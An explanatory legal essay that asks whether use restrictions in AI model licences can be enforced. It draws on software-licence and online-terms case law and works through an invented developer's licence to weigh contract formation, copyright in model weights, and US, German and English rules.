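# Are use restrictions in AI model licences enforceable? The precedent of software licences

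## Software licences, AI model licences and the restrictions they contain

An AI model licence is the set of terms on which a developer lets other people run, copy or alter a trained AI model. Many of these licences also restrict use. Some bar commercial use or use by very large companies, and others bar a list of harmful purposes or the building of a rival model. Software publishers have attached similar limits to ordinary programs for decades, and courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on many of them. Courts have rarely ruled on the AI terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaches, but that none had sought money or a court order. Any judgement about whether the AI terms are enforceable therefore rests mostly on the software cases and how well they apply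 to AI models.

### Copyright and contract

One of the two kinds of legal right that a software licence draws on is copyright, which the owner can enforce against anyone who copies the work, even a stranger with whom they have had no dealings. But the law limits the owner's control to a fixed list of acts. In the United States, these are copying, adapting and distributing the work, and performing or displaying it in public. Merely using the work is not on the list, so someone who reads a cookbook and then opens a restaurant owes the publisher nothing.

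A contract can cover any conduct the parties agree on, including how a program is used. For example, a customer might promise to run a program only for teaching. But a promise generally binds only the person who made it. If the customer gives the disc to a friend, the friend has made no promise, so the publisher has to rely on copyright.

Most software licences permit the customer to do something the publisher could otherwise forbid, and also contain promises by the customer. A problem arises when the publisher has no underlying right, because there is then nothing to permit. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, ask whether a person can control how others use something that the person supplied but does not own. People who think in terms of land tend to answer yes, while those who think in terms of copyrights and patents tend to answer no, since it would be odd for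 a dictionary publisher to control how readers use the words they learned from it.

Copyright gives software publishers more control over use than it gives book publishers, because a computer must copy a program into its memory to run it. US courts have counted this as copying, and the EU's Software Directive expressly reserves it to the copyright owner. A publisher can therefore treat unlicensed use of a program as infringement.

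The makers of the first mainframe computers shared source code freely with customers because they earned their money on the hardware, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk. Once companies began to sell programs separately, they were subject to US rules that favour buyers. The first-sale rule lets the buyer of a copy resell it or give it away without the publisher's permission. A separate provision lets the owner of a copy of a program make the copies needed to run it, plus a backup.

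Both of those rights belong to the *owner* of a copy. Publishers responded by declaring that customers bought only a licence and that the copy remained the publisher's property. They hoped this would let them stop resale and charge businesses more than students for the same code. Courts have not always accepted the label. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a US federal appeals court held that a customer who received a program under tight limits on transfer and use was only a licensee. But two years later, in *UsedSoft v. Oracle*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a permanent licence for a one-off fee as a sale, whatever the contract called it.

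### Weights, copies and services

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The user needs separate software to load and run the weights, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley.

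An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download and run it regardless of what the licence allows. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

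An open-weight model is much like a program on a disc, in that the user holds a copy, runs it in private and can pass it on. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3 "without interacting with its maker", as the newsletter Interconnected put it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its older open-weight models, give Google a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" and require users to delete every copy once Google ends the agreement. Neither term has much effect on a copy on a disconnected machine. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that open-weight developers often have no practical way to detect misuse, let alone undo it.

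Unlike programs, which people write, model weights come from a training process, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page follows the pattern of an old software licence and defines its "Software" to include the model weights, but that definition cannot create a copyright if the law does not grant one.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. The user sends text and receives text back through an account or a programming interface, but never holds a copy of the weights. A telephone service is the better comparison here, because the provider can cut the customer off. Databricks, which offers Moonshot's Kimi models to its business customers, provides that it "may immediately suspend or terminate" access if it reasonably suspects a breach, and it can do so without going to court.

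The same model can be available for download and through an API on different terms. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what rules applied to projects that called Gemma 4 through Google's API. Google answered that the service terms and the Prohibited Use Policy applied, because the user had not downloaded the weights. The downloaded version comes under a permissive licence with no list of prohibited uses.

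### What the licences restrict

Non-commercial clauses let a developer give a model to researchers and hobbyists while selling it to businesses. Visitors to the download page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an image generator, must click "Agree" to a non-commercial licence before they can access the files. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) are for companies in the EU that want to host models of this family for business. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2026) requires "prior written authorization" for any commercial use of its M2.7 model.

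A field-of-use limit restricts use by purpose or line of business. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, has begun to use one against products that compete with its own. Its licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, requires companies in two kinds of business to get Alibaba's permission before any commercial use, whatever their size, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The two are selling access to models and offering what Alibaba calls an "AI Work Assistant", meaning mainly coding and office tools. The licence for a sister model, Qwen3.8-Max, names Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants and leaves out translation and shopping tools.

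Scale limits apply only to large users. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and whose group took in more than $20 million over any 12 months, though purely internal use is exempt. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to get Meta's individual permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out. Software publishers have more often based their limits on the number of machines.

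Bans on harmful uses usually appear in an acceptable-use policy, a separate list that the licence incorporates. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, among other things, bars users from connecting the model to tools "designed to generate unlawful content". Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, combine a list of forbidden uses with an otherwise free right to use and share the model.

Bans on competing are the most distinctive AI licence terms and the easiest to misreport. Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta's Llama 3 licence forbade using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* still lists a ban on training competitors among the terms of "Meta's Llama license", but the Llama 4 licence has no such ban. A developer who trains another model with Llama 4's outputs and distributes it need only put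 "Llama" at the start of its name. The older ban still exists, though. *Change record* (2026), from the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, shows that Meta updated web links in the Llama 3 licence on 13 August 2026. Such bans are common among hosted models. Henderson and Lemley found providers whose terms assigned the user any rights in the outputs but also forbade the user to compete with the provider.

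Some developers also exclude certain countries or regions from their licences. Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea. A company representative attributed the American exclusion to copyright litigation with Hollywood studios.

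All of these limits would soon lapse if they did not bind each new holder of the model file, so licensors require users to pass the terms on. Google obliges anyone who shares an older Gemma model to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user, which creates a chain of contracts, each between the person sharing the model and the person receiving it. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License*, anyone who passes on the model must supply the licence and state that the recipient's rights come directly from Black Forest Labs, which gives the company a claim to a direct relationship even with recipients it does not know.

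### Which terms apply in late 2026

Restrictions like these are prominent but not typical. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT require users to do little more than keep the copyright and licence notices, and they do not allow for limits on use. Alibaba nevertheless publishes a usage policy for Qwen models that it releases under such licences, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the licences or on the models' pages.

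Since then several developers have changed their licence terms, though not all in the same direction. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0. Meta chose the same licence for its new Muse Glimmer model, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Moonshot tightened its terms, and Alibaba now licenses its models differently depending on their size.

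| Developer | Earlier release and terms | Later release and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma models before Gemma 4: list of prohibited uses, with a duty to pass it on | Gemma 4 (April 2026): Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025): user limit and acceptable-use policy | Muse Glimmer (August 2026): Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | Early models: own licence with use restrictions | V4-Pro (August 2026 version): MIT |
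| Zhipu | First ChatGLM-6B: non-commercial research only | GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026): MIT |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026): no commercial use without authorization | M3 (June 2026): authorization needed only above $20 million in yearly revenue from the product |
| Moonshot AI | K2 (July 2025): very large products must display the model's name | K3 (July 2026): large sellers of model access need a separate agreement |
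| Alibaba | Many earlier Qwen models: Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B: Apache 2.0. Qwen3.8-Max: separate licence for model-access and work-assistant businesses above $50 million in revenue |

Releasing a new model under a new licence does not by itself loosen the terms on older models. Google still publishes the Gemma terms for models released before Gemma 4, and modified them on 1 April 2026, the day before it announced Gemma 4. Anyone who runs an older model has to check the licence for that version.

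### An invented licence

Suppose a developer called Tarn publishes the weights of a language model, Tarn-1. Tarn's licence lets anyone download and run the model, but only for research, on at most 50 machines, and never for weapons targeting or to train a competing model. The machine limit comes from traditional software licensing, where courts have dealt most with such terms. The other three restrictions closely resemble terms in AI model licences.

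Four users cause problems for Tarn. A university laboratory accepts the terms and runs the model on 80 machines. A start-up also accepts them and uses the model to answer customers' email. A drone manufacturer copies the weights from another website, without seeing Tarn's page, and uses them to pick targets. A rival developer buys a collection of Tarn-1's outputs from a third party and trains its own model on them.

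Tarn can sue in copyright, in contract or in both, and it does not need every argument to succeed. If the weights have no copyright, it may still have a contract claim against the laboratory. If the drone manufacturer never agreed to anything, a copyright claim may still reach it. Where both routes fail, a perfectly drafted clause is worth nothing in court. The questions run roughly in this order:

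1. Did the user agree to the terms? The laboratory and the start-up did. The drone manufacturer has a good case that it did not.
2. Is there a protected work? Without copyright in the weights, Tarn has no right against the world, and only its contracts are left.
3. What type of clause did the user break? If the 50-machine limit is a condition on the permission itself, the laboratory's extra copies can infringe copyright. If it is only a promise, Tarn has a contract claim and nothing more.
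4. Does copyright law override the contract? US federal law displaces some state-law contract claims, and EU law voids terms that take away certain rights of software users.
5. Does the conduct fall within the clause? The start-up may argue that it was running a trial and that a trial is research.
6. Is this defendant bound? The rival dealt only with the seller of the outputs, and never with Tarn.
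7. What remedy would help? Tarn gave the model away, so its lost income may be hard to show, and an order to delete one copy does not recall the others.

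## Whether a user has agreed to the terms

Tarn has a contract claim only against someone who agreed to its licence, though that person need not have read the terms. US courts ask whether the user knew about the terms, or had fair notice of them, and then did something that a reasonable person would take as acceptance. Publishers of boxed software litigated that test in the 1990s, and website owners are litigating it now. Most of the recent disputes concern arbitration clauses, which keep customers out of court, or clauses that fix where a customer may sue. These cases matter for AI licences because the use restrictions usually sit in the same document as such clauses, so a user who did not accept the document has not accepted the restrictions either.

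### Terms inside the box

ProCD, a US company, spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into one database, which it sold on CD-ROM with a search program. Businesses valued the data more than households did, because businesses could extract mailing lists from it and most households only wanted to look up a number. ProCD charged the public about $150 for a set of five discs and charged trade customers more. This pricing would fail if businesses bought the consumer version, and shops could not tell which customers were businesses. ProCD therefore licensed the consumer version for non-commercial use only. It stated on the outside of the box that restrictions applied, and gave the full terms in the manual and on the screen whenever the program ran.

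Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version from a shop in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994. He formed a company that sold online access to the listings for less than ProCD's commercial price, and he later bought two updated sets. The trial court ruled for Zeidenberg, reasoning that a buyer cannot agree to terms hidden inside a box. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, reversed that ruling in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996).

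Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a seller may decide how a buyer can accept its offer. ProCD had proposed a contract that the buyer would accept by using the software after a chance to read the licence. Zeidenberg used it, and could not proceed in the program until he had indicated acceptance. The licence allowed him to return the product for a refund if he disliked the terms. Easterbrook compared this with airline tickets and insurance policies, where people pay first and receive the detailed terms afterwards. He accepted that courts could still refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and that a buyer who found a demand for another $10,000 in the box could send the package back.

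The ruling in ProCD v. Zeidenberg is the closest software precedent for AI weights, which may also lack copyright protection. The court assumed that the telephone listings had none, so ProCD's control over them rested on the contract. It also held that federal copyright law did not displace that contract, but US courts disagree on that separate issue.

Five years earlier the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had refused to enforce terms printed on a box. Step-Saver, which sold computer systems to doctors' and lawyers' offices, bought 142 copies of an operating program from a publisher called The Software Link. It ordered by telephone and then sent a purchase order, and the publisher shipped the goods with an invoice. Neither company mentioned warranties in these exchanges, but the box carried a licence that disclaimed nearly all of them and treated opening the package as acceptance.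 When the systems failed, at least twelve customers sued Step-Saver, which wanted the publisher to bear the cost.

In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), the court held that the companies already had a contract, because one had shipped the goods and the other had paid for them, and that the licence was only a proposal to add terms. It relied on section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that almost every US state has adopted. Under that section, a buyer who simply carries on after receiving new terms has not accepted them. The court reached this result even though the box offered a refund to buyers who returned it unopened within 15 days.

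In *Klocek v. Gateway, Inc.* (2000), a federal trial court in Kansas applied similar reasoning to a consumer and declined to follow *ProCD*. William Klocek bought a Gateway computer that came with four pages of terms in the box. Under those terms, a buyer who kept the computer for more than five days agreed to settle any dispute by arbitration in Chicago. The court reasoned that in an ordinary sale the buyer makes the offer and the seller accepts it, so the contract is complete before the buyer sees what is in the box. A consumer must then expressly agree to any additional terms, and the court did not count keeping the computer for more than five days as express agreement.

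These cases are hard to reconcile completely. The Kansas court suggested that the results depend at least partly on whether the parties made their contract before or after the seller disclosed its terms. Zeidenberg had some notice on the box and had to click past the licence, whereas Klocek had no such notice and did not have to click anything. Four years later the same Kansas court upheld a software licence that a business customer had accepted by clicking, according to Stanford CIS (2004), a university centre for internet law.

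An AI developer can avoid most of this difficulty by showing the terms on a web page before releasing the file. Tarn's users also pay nothing, so a user who objects to the terms can decline the download.

### Links, buttons and tick boxes

Netscape gave away a program called SmartDownload on its website. Visitors clicked a "Download" button, and only those who scrolled further down the page would have found an invitation to review and agree to the licence. Several users later sued, alleging that the program secretly reported their downloads, and Netscape invoked the licence's arbitration clause. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit in New York held that a reasonably careful user would not have noticed the terms, so clicking "Download" did not show agreement to them. The court noted that Netscape was urging people to download free software immediately, and open-weight models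 are offered in much the same way.

Courts now sort online terms by how the user supposedly accepts them. The main categories, with AI examples, are:

| Form | What the user does | Usual result in US courts | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Merely uses the site | Unenforceable without actual knowledge of the terms | A licence file beside weights that anyone can download |
| Sign-in wrap | Presses a button such as "Continue" near a notice that links to the terms | Depends on the design of the page | The sign-up page for xAI's chatbot Grok |
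| Clickwrap | Clicks "I agree" or ticks a box | Enforceable | The download page for FLUX.2 [dev] |

Scrollwrap, a stricter form of clickwrap, makes the user scroll through the whole document before agreeing.

The leading recent decision on sign-in wraps is *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to fitness classes in January 2020. ClassPass paused its charges during the pandemic, and she sued after it resumed them. The company argued that she had accepted an arbitration clause because three successive screens had linked to its terms.

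The court applied a two-part test. A website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement to them. On the first screen, the notice was in small grey type below a button for signing up with Facebook, where someone using an email address had no reason to look. The second screen had a notice that "signing up" meant agreeing, but its only button was labelled "Continue". The third put "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", without explaining that pressing it meant acceptance. The court held that the three screens together were not enough either, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented. In his view, Chabolla had seen three conspicuous notices and agreed three times, and the majority had rejected designs that the court had previously approved.

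Bybee also warned that small differences between websites would produce opposite results, and he has largely proved right. Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce another sign-in wrap (Fenwick, *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, 2025). Goldman, a law professor, described three rulings within ten days that August in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025). A dating site won because it had a compulsory tick box, and the retailer Lands' End lost because the link to its terms did not work. A video service won with a sign-in wrap that Goldman could not easily distinguish from those that had failed.

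Court rulings have remained mixed in 2026. A federal judge in California upheld ClassPass's terms in a different lawsuit (Goldman, 2026, *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*). On 31 August the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld part of a decision refusing to enforce the terms of SimpliSafe, a home-security company, and reversed the rest. Courts elsewhere also disagree. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit found a link too inconspicuous while the Sixth Circuit upheld a similar arrangement. In a case against Cleo AI, a trial court held some users to the terms and released another, because they had seen different screens.

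Clickwrap has avoided this problem. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a credit union's form that required users to select "Agree", and repeated its earlier remark that "clickwrap is the safest choice".

### How people obtain AI models

Tarn is in a strong position against the laboratory and the start-up if both clicked "I agree" before the download began. Henderson and Lemley found that Meta and Stability AI required such a click on the official pages for their Llama and Stable Diffusion models. The remaining difficulty is mostly proving that the click happened and what terms it covered. KQED reported that the plaintiffs in a 2026 suit against xAI complained that the company had produced no screenshot of its sign-up screens and had not shown which plaintiff had seen which screen. Tarn would need to keep a dated copy of its page and a record of the account that clicked.

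Hosted models more often rely on a notice at sign-up, and xAI has already lost a ruling over one. Austin Skaggs, who had used Grok since September 2025, sued over the alleged disclosure of his private queries. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. On 13 August 2026 the judge refused, because Skaggs had never agreed to those terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the order, which covered two screens. At sign-up, the notice was at the very bottom of a black page, in grey type with white links. It came after a line for people who already had an account, where a new user would probably have stopped reading. The chat page had a notice that messaging Grok meant agreement, but it was far below the box where users type.

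xAI won one point. Skaggs had opened an account when he did not need one and had used it repeatedly for sensitive subjects, so he should have expected some terms to apply. That expectation could not make up for a notice he was unlikely to see. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, thought the defects were easy to avoid. Henderson and Lemley similarly call the requirements for a valid contract minimal. They found that Anthropic's Claude required users to accept terms in order to create an account, while ChatGPT displayed a blue link to its terms on the home screen.

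Skaggs was also a more sympathetic litigant than most of the people a developer would want to hold to a use restriction. Page design matters only when the user did not know of the terms. The judge in the Grok case distinguished two earlier rulings in favour of xAI and its affiliate X because the plaintiffs in those cases had admitted seeing the terms. A rival AI company whose lawyers have studied a provider's ban on competing would struggle to argue that it missed the terms because the type was too faint.

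Many downloads involve no web page. An engineer can write a script that downloads weights directly from a repository, leaving the licence unopened in a separate file. If the repository requires a click before it issues access credentials, the engineer has already agreed to the terms and the script merely uses that permission. Without such a step, the position resembles *Specht*. Repeated access can change the outcome, however. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software automatically queried a database of domain-name owners every day. The terms appeared only after each query, but the company admitted that it knew about them, and the Second Circuit held that it could not keep taking the data while rejecting the terms.

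AI agents raise a further problem because they can click "I agree" themselves. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Parties can still dispute whether the owner authorised a particular click. It is also unclear how the *Chabolla* test would apply to an agent that reads the page's code, since it can read faint grey text as easily as any other. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, treats the application of existing law to these transactions as an open question.

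Some models can be used without an account. The nearest precedent is *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), in which Meta sued a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. A federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting posts that could be seen without logging in, because it read the terms as governing account holders' conduct while they used the service. The ruling suggests that a provider who opens a chatbot to everyone should not expect its account terms to cover anonymous users, though it does not establish that a website can never bind a visitor without an account.

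The drone manufacturer in the Tarn example is in an even better position because it never visited Tarn's site. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may have nothing to agree to.

### Terms that change later

Developers often put their lists of forbidden uses on a web page, which they can edit at any time. If Tarn added a ban on medical uses a year after the laboratory downloaded the model, the laboratory's duty to obey it would again depend on whether the laboratory had notice of the change and accepted it.

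Emailing users may be enough to bind them to new terms. Tile, which makes tracking devices, emailed its customers in October 2023 to announce new terms that would apply to anyone who kept using its apps after a deadline. One customer found the message in a spam folder months later and another never saw it. Both had used the service after the deadline, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that both had accepted the terms. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, criticised the court for ignoring the amendment provisions in Tile's earlier terms. The court declined to hold that a mass email would suffice in every case, and in August 2026 it ruled the other way in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher*, deciding that sending workers an arbitration agreement did not mean they had assented to it, as Overley (2026) reported in *Unread Arbitration Emails Are Unenforceable, 9th Circ. Rules*.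 Neither decision is binding precedent, but Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, expect litigants to cite *Rickes* well beyond employment cases.

A clause that lets one side change the terms at will can also undermine the original agreement. In *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025), a credit-card company could change any term at its "sole discretion", so the Fourth Circuit held that its promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning that it did not bind the company. In August 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to a rent-payment website, even though tenants had ticked a box to accept its terms. Both decisions rest on Maryland law, and the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change-in-Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement Illusory* (2025) quotes the judges' comment that other states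 may "adopt or reject Maryland's approach".

This objection is probably weaker against use restrictions than against arbitration clauses. Maryland courts examine the promise to arbitrate on its own, so the company must have given something in return for that specific promise. Tarn has already handed over the weights, which benefit the user whatever happens to the policy afterwards.

Whether the laboratory agreed to the new restriction is more doubtful. It already has the file and may never look at Tarn's site again, in which case it receives no notice and does nothing that could count as acceptance. Google modified its terms for older Gemma models in April 2026, and a person running a copy from 2024 on a private machine is in much the same position. Tarn's best argument would be that the original licence incorporated the policy as amended from time to time. Courts disagree about such clauses,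 and Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on updated terms generally. A hosted provider can avoid this problem by requiring users to accept a new clickwrap at their next log-in before they can continue using the service.

### Terms that a court may still refuse

A court can refuse to enforce a clause even if the user validly accepted the terms. In the United States, the general safeguard is the doctrine of unconscionability. California courts require some unfairness in how the contract was made, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form or a buried term, and some unfairness in its content, though more of one can make up for less of the other. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a federal court applied this test to the terms of Second Life, an online virtual world, and refused to enforce the arbitration clause. The operator could freeze a user's account and keep the money in it while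 the user had to pursue a costly arbitration. A research-only limit on a free model is much harder to challenge this way, because the user gives up little and can choose another model. A ban on weapons targeting would also be hard to call oppressive.

German law goes further. Sections 305 to 310 of the Civil Code regulate standard terms, which one party drafts for repeated use and presents to the other without real negotiation. They bind a consumer only if the consumer had clear notice of them and a reasonable chance to read them. A surprising clause does not become part of the contract. Under section 307, a clause is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith, and a clause can be void simply because it is unclear.

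Section 307 also protects businesses, which sets German law apart from most other systems. If Tarn's licence were under German law, the start-up could argue that "research only" was too vague, or that a permanent ban on training competing models was unreasonable. Tarn would reply that the research limit merely describes what it is licensing, and German courts do not normally review the basic subject of a bargain for fairness. That reply is weaker for the ban on competing, which restricts conduct outside the use of the model. If the start-up won, the court would strike out the whole clause rather than narrow it. However, many AI licences are governed by Californian or other foreign law. A German company that accepts such a licence usually loses the protection of German rules, although a German consumer usually keeps it.

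English courts look first at whether the terms became part of the contract. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a software error showed a player of an online lottery game matching numbers that suggested a £1 million prize, when under the operator's rules she had won £10. The Court of Appeal held that the rules bound her because she had clicked to accept them when opening her account and could have read them through a link. The operator did not have to make her scroll through them. The judges added that an unusual or onerous term would need more prominent notice. A ban on working on any competing model might well be such a term, but a non-commercial limit stated at the top of the download page would not.

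Once a term is part of the contract, English law protects a business from it much less than German law does. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets courts set aside unfair terms, but only in consumer contracts. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 covers contracts between businesses, but it mainly concerns clauses that exclude or limit liability. Tarn's start-up could use the 1977 Act to challenge a disclaimer, but probably not the research-only restriction.

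## Whether model weights are protected by copyright

Tarn has no contract with the drone manufacturer, so it would need the kind of copyright claim that a software publisher has against a stranger who copies its program. Both that claim and any copyright claim over the laboratory's copies on machines 51 to 80 depend on whether copyright covers the weights.

There is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and Chae and colleagues think protection unlikely. Henderson and Lemley make the fullest case against it, arguing that no human writes the weights and that the weights are functional. They add that a developer cannot rely instead on copyright in the training data or in the software supplied with the model.

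### Who writes the numbers

US copyright law requires a human author. The leading case began when the Copyright Office refused to register a picture for Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as its only author. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal, holding that works created entirely by an autonomous AI system are ineligible for copyright, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but allows the Court to take up the issue later, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

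Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution to the picture, which limits what his case can settle about weights. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, and an AI developer would make the same argument about its weights. The court did not consider it because Thaler had given it up earlier.

The Copyright Office's guidance on works made partly by people and partly by AI is therefore more useful. In 2023 the Office said that a human must have "actually formed" the traditional elements of authorship. It compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist, since the machine decides how to carry them out. Its January 2025 report called human authorship a bedrock requirement, as the law firm Neal & Leroy describes in *Taking a Closer Look*, and concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count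 as the output's author.

Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning from what AI systems produce to the systems themselves. They argue that engineers who choose the data and the training method are in much the same position as a user who writes a prompt. The technical account in the English High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, shows how little of the work anyone does by hand. The weights start as random values. The training software takes a small batch of examples, calculates which change to the weights would most improve the model's predictions on them, and moves the weights a step in that direction. It repeats this until it has gone through all the data, often more than once. A single image has only a limited effect, because the other images in its batch also influence each change.

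Developers can reply that people don't write compiled code by hand either. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a maker of Apple-compatible computers had copied Apple's operating system programs in this form, and the Third Circuit held that copyright protected them. Like object code, weights are long files of numbers that only a machine can use.

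Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written text. This seems right. A compiler translates the programmer's source code line by line, and the programmer could in principle do the same by hand. Training code specifies how to adjust the weights, but their final values also depend on billions of examples that the programmer did not write and mostly has not read.

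Photography is a better comparison for the developer. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although light and chemicals had formed the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and lighting. Tarn's engineers similarly choose which texts to include and in what proportions, how large the model should be, and what behaviour to reward in the later stages of training. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer copyright blog, considers whether such high-level control could be enough for authorship and finds this debatable, since the outcome of training is often unpredictable and hard to interpret. Tarn's engineers could not trace a number in the file to a particular choice in the way a photographer can trace the pose in a picture.

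Targeted training brings the developer somewhat closer to the result. Henderson and Lemley mention researchers who collected texts with a chosen political outlook and trained a model on them until it tended to answer in that way. They still regard the researchers as at least as far removed from the weights as a user is from a picture made by prompting. Other techniques edit particular behaviours directly, but these edits affect only a small part of what a model does. Even if a court found some human authorship, the protection would probably be narrow. People who register works containing AI-generated material have to disclaim that material, and it is hard to see what Tarn would have left after disclaiming the weights that the training process set.

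### Whether weights are purely functional

US copyright does not extend to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes. Courts have used this rule to deny protection to the functional parts of programs. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are functional throughout, because their only purpose is to turn inputs into outputs. EU law has a similar rule. In *BSA* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its form. The Wolters Kluwer post treats this as the hardest obstacle to copyright in weights.

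The developer has two decent replies. First, in most of the US cases the defendant copied an interface or some other functional element and wrote the rest of the program afresh, whereas someone who downloads Tarn-1 copies the entire file. Second, a model's function does not dictate its weights, because if Tarn trained its model again from a different random start, it would get different numbers that worked about as well. The Third Circuit used the same reasoning when Franklin argued that an operating system was a mere method of operation. It answered that if other programs could perform the same function, Apple's program was one expression among several.

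But chance accounts for much of the difference between the two sets of numbers. Apple's programmers chose how to write their program, while Tarn's engineers would have received one set of weights instead of another without choosing it. The reply therefore weakens the argument from function but raises the question of authorship again, on which Tarn's position is much worse.

### Protection from the data or the software

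A developer might claim that its weights encode a protected collection of data. US law protects compilations, but only if someone selected or arranged the contents with at least minimal creativity. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory did not meet this standard, and that the labour of gathering the listings made no difference. An AI developer's expense likewise does not earn it protection. This is a serious limitation because weights are the largest single investment in building a model, according to The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code it is the weights*, an Indian legal commentary.

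Training sets rarely meet the test of creative selection. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers generally do not own the texts they train on. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Deliberate, individual filtering decisions might qualify, but the copyright would then cover only those decisions.

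A developer with a carefully edited dataset would still have to show that the weights derive from it. Under US law, one work derives from another only if the two are substantially similar, and a file of numbers does not resemble a selection of documents. The influence of any one document varies greatly, and later training can erase it. If Tarn had used some of the documents unlawfully, the Copyright Act would also deny it protection for any part of the work in which they appear.

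The software that comes with a model is the part most likely to be protected by copyright. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, contrasts human-written code, which may qualify as a literary work, with weights, which result from training rather than human authorship. Configuration files and documentation may also qualify, though the model's overall design probably does not. If the drone manufacturer copied Tarn's whole repository, it probably infringed copyright in some part of it.

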